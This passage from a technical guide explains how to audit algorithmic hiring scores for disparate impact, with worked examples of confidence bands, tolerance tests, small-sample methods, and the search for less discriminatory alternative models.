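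*Fast and Fair Simultaneous Confidence Bands for Functional Parameters* (2019) divides the permitted error between parts of the range, so someone who cares only about strict cutoffs could read the part of the band that covers them and know its error rate.

### Whether the gap exceeds the tolerance

At a cutoff of 55, the second auditor's interval of 0.46 to 0.84 excludes 1 but includes 0.80, so the data show a disparity but don't show that the true ratio is below four-fifths.

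*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) builds its tests around this distinction. The auditor first sets a tolerance, the largest acceptable gap, and specifies which group might be disadvantaged. *Violation certification* then tests whether the data show that the gap exceeds the tolerance, and limits false declarations to 5% even if the true gap exactly equals the tolerance. *Sensitivity screening* allows more false alerts when the gap is near the tolerance, to miss fewer real violations.

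Tang and colleagues measure gaps as differences, but the same logic works for ratios. With a tolerance of 0.80, a one-sided test at the cutoff of 55 gives a p-value of 0.053. The auditor cannot certify a violation, because the highest plausible ratio is 0.803. At a cutoff of 60 the p-value is 0.037, but an auditor who moved to 60 after seeing this would be choosing the cutoff to get the result. A vendor checking its own model would do better to screen for possible violations, since a false alert only leads to some extra analysis, but a regulator about to accuse an employer needs certification.

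### The smallest gap the data can show

Before looking at any results, the auditor can calculate the smallest gaps that a two-sided 5% test would detect 80% of the time with 400 and 100 applicants. The table gives these gaps.

| What the auditor compares | Smallest detectable impact ratio | Equivalent score gap (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rates, 10% of group A passing | about 0.2 | 0.74 |
| Pass rates, 50% of group A passing | 0.69 | 0.40 |
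| Pass rates, 90% of group A passing | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Average scores | – | 0.31 |

"Not significant" at the strict cutoff therefore means only that the disparity was not enormous.

When a group is small, a significance test can be unable to detect discrimination at some cutoffs. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculate that when a system rejects 90% of everyone, a group needs at least 35 members, all rejected, before a 5% test can find it disadvantaged. If each person has a 90% chance of rejection, all 35 are rejected 2.5% of the time (0.9 to the power of 35), which is the threshold for each side of a two-sided 5% test. At that cutoff, the test cannot detect discrimination against a group of 20 even if all 20 are rejected.

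### By job and by hurdle

A vendor's combined curve can hide disparities within jobs, so each job needs its own curve. Splitting the data makes the estimates less precise. If the 500 applicants had applied for two jobs in equal numbers, the interval at a cutoff of 55 would widen from 0.46–0.84 to 0.40–0.96 for each job, even if the ratio stayed at 0.62. The auditor can report each job separately and add a Mantel–Haenszel test that combines them.

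Each hurdle also needs its own figure. In the earlier example of two cutoffs on one score, the software rejected everyone below 42.2 and a recruiter interviewed only those who scored 67.8 or more. With the counts here, the software's ratio is 0.87 and the recruiter's is 0.46 (4 of 78 against 40 of 360).

The variances of the log ratios at the two steps add up to 0.003 + 0.259 = 0.262. About 99% of this total comes from the recruiter's step, where only four members of group B passed, so collecting more records of the software's rejections would hardly improve the estimate for the whole process.

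### Fixing the analysis in advance

Before anyone opens the data, the auditor should write down which groups, jobs, period, tolerance, tests and range of cutoffs the audit will use.

The choice of cutoff range alone can change the conclusion. For cutoffs from 42.2 to 67.8, the band at 55 just reaches 1. If the auditor had committed to cutoffs from 50 to 60, the multiplier would fall from 3.05 to about 2.75 and the band at 55 would run from 0.40 to 0.96. The auditor should base the range on the employer's actual cutoffs and extend it to any stricter ones that recruiters might plausibly use.

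### When the data are thin

With only four successful applicants from group B, the auditor using the 67.8 cutoff needs more evidence, and the simplest way to get it is to cover a longer period. Detecting a gap between success rates of 10% and 3.7% 80% of the time would take about 173 members of group B and 691 of group A, or 1.7 times the present numbers. If the true ratio were 0.80, the audit would need about 20 times the present numbers. The auditor must also assume that the model, the cutoff and the kind of people applying stayed the same over the longer period. If a vendor retrains its model in June, a year of data covers two different scoring systems.

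A Bayesian calculation is another option for small groups. Ferrara and colleagues use one whenever fewer than 30 people in either group passed or failed, which here applies at 67.8 and 42.2. It starts from a flat prior, which treats every combination of pass rates as equally likely, and updates on the counts. At 67.8, the 95% interval for group B's pass rate runs from about 10 points below group A's to slightly above it. The method handles small counts correctly, but it can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only four passes.

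Similar jobs do contain more information, and a *hierarchical model* uses it. The model treats each job's true ratio as one draw from a spread of ratios across jobs, and pulls a noisy estimate towards the average. The job's own data get a weight of

τ² / (τ² + *s*²),

where *s* is the standard deviation of this job's estimate and τ is the standard deviation of the true values between jobs, both on the logarithmic scale.

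Suppose the employer's other jobs average a ratio of 0.60 at the same strictness, and τ is 0.2. At the cutoff of 67.8, *s* is 0.51, so the job's own data get 13% of the weight and the other jobs get 87%. The estimate moves from 0.40 to 0.57, and its interval narrows from 0.15–1.09 to 0.39–0.82. If this job really is worse than the rest, the new estimate will hide much of the difference. With τ at 0.5, the estimate is 0.49 and the interval is 0.24–0.99. An auditor with data on few jobs can hardly tell which τ is right, and should report results for several values.

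Vendors are well placed to do this because many clients use the same model. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for clients who each evaluate a shared model on their own data. It balances separate estimates for each group, which are unbiased but noisy, against a single estimate for everybody, which is stable but wrong if the groups differ. The method uses group averages and counts that clients can share without handing over applicants' records. In tests on speech recognition and tabular data, adding even one other client's results made the estimates more accurate.

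SureMap also helps with combined categories such as Black women. It assumes that part of a group's result comes from sex, part from race and part from the combination, and it estimates from the data how large each part tends to be. It also assumes that individual outcomes vary equally in every group, which fits pass rates poorly at strict cutoffs. At a cutoff of 67.8, the variance is about 0.09 in group A and 0.04 in group B.

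*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) observes that auditors often leave small groups out or merge them into "other". The paper reports reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 people by using data from related groups. That seems better than omitting them, provided the auditor publishes the raw counts alongside the modelled figures.

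### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

Once an audit has found a disparity, the employer and any plaintiff want to know whether another procedure would serve the business equally well with less disparity. The employer could lower the cutoff, but changing what goes into the score is often much cheaper.

Sackett and colleagues illustrate this with an employer that combines an ability test and a structured interview and passes a tenth of applicants. For each level of validity, they find the weights that give the highest impact ratio. These combinations form a *Pareto frontier*, where neither validity nor the impact ratio can be improved without lowering the other. The last column below shows validity recalculated with the revised estimates given earlier (0.31 for ability tests and 0.42 for interviews), keeping the chapter's other figures.

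| Weight on the ability test | Impact ratio | Validity in the chapter | Validity, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| 30% | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| 20% | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0% | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

In the chapter's figures, giving up 5% of the validity raises the ratio from 0.27 to 0.37. To reach 0.37 by loosening the cutoff instead, the employer would have to pass 25% of white applicants rather than 10%, and the average performance advantage of those who passed would fall by about 28%. With the revised validities, lowering the ability test's weight from 53% to 30% loses no validity, because 53% was already too high.

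These results depend on normal curves and on validities that the employer usually takes from other people's research. Sackett and colleagues advise trying a range of values for any uncertain input. They also treat choosing a point on the frontier as a value judgement. In their view the method is lawful because every applicant's score gets the same weights, but going by its 2026 opinion, the Justice Department would object to weights chosen to alter the racial balance.

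Machine-learning models offer many more alternatives because equally accurate ones often differ in disparate impact, as *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains. But searching through them can easily produce misleading results. Suppose a vendor builds 20 models with the same true ratio of 0.62 at a cutoff of 55 and tests them on samples the size of this one. If the test results were independent, the best model would show a ratio of about 0.83 by luck. The results would vary less if the models were tested on the same applicants, but the vendor should still confirm the best model's result on new applicants.

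Outsiders have a harder time because a plaintiff normally has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists, often without the model, the training data or the money to train a competing model. Bommasani and colleagues had 4.2 million scored applications but still could not tell whether pymetrics had such an alternative, because they had not seen how it developed its models.

In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) propose a way for the plaintiff to estimate the frontier for a model of the defendant's size without training one that large. This requires test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and of how much data the developer trained it on. The plaintiff trains a set of small models, each with a different penalty for group disparity, and records each one's prediction error and disparity.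 The plaintiff then fits a formula with seven constants to the best of these models and uses it to predict the frontier for the large one. As few as seven small models could be enough. If the defendant's model lies far from the predicted frontier, a less discriminatory model of equal accuracy probably exists.

In experiments on 10,000 synthetic records, the predicted curves matched the results for different model sizes well, but several sets of constants fitted about equally well. Cen and colleagues call the method conservative because small models rarely reach the true frontier, though this is less certain when the curves are extrapolated to a much larger model. They also suggest choosing a fitted curve that lies below all the observed points, which would make the defendant's model look worse.

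A more basic difficulty for hiring is that their gap compares the groups' average predicted probabilities, not their pass rates at a cutoff. Two models with the same average gap can have very different impact ratios when the cutoff selects the top tenth. Their method also allows models that use group membership as an input, which the 1991 ban on adjusting scores by race would probably forbid. It could still help a plaintiff persuade a judge to order access to the real model, which Cen and colleagues suggest as a fallback.

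### What the scores leave out

The curve includes only people who have a score. Suppose 130 members of group B began the application and 30 gave up before finishing, while nobody in group A did. Counting all 130, group B's pass rate at a cutoff of 55 is 24% (31 of 130), and the impact ratio is 0.48 instead of 0.62. Bommasani and colleagues removed unscored applications from their data, as an audit of scores has to. There is no record of people who never saw the advertisement, or who saw it and decided not to apply.

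Missing group labels can matter just as much. If another 50 members of group B had applied without reporting their race, the ratio at 55 could be anywhere from 0.41, if none of them passed, to 1.08, if all of them did, with group A's pass rate held at 50%. To publish this range, an auditor needs only a guess at how many applicants did not report their race, not an assumption about who chooses to report it.

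The employer also can't tell from the scores alone whether they predict performance. It has to track how the people it hires perform. Suppose it hires all 44 who scored 67.8 or more and later finds a correlation of 0.30 between their scores and their performance. The 95% interval runs from 0.00 to 0.55, so the data are consistent with both a nearly useless test and one better than any in the table of selection methods. The correlation is also affected by range restriction, since all 44 come from the top of the score range.
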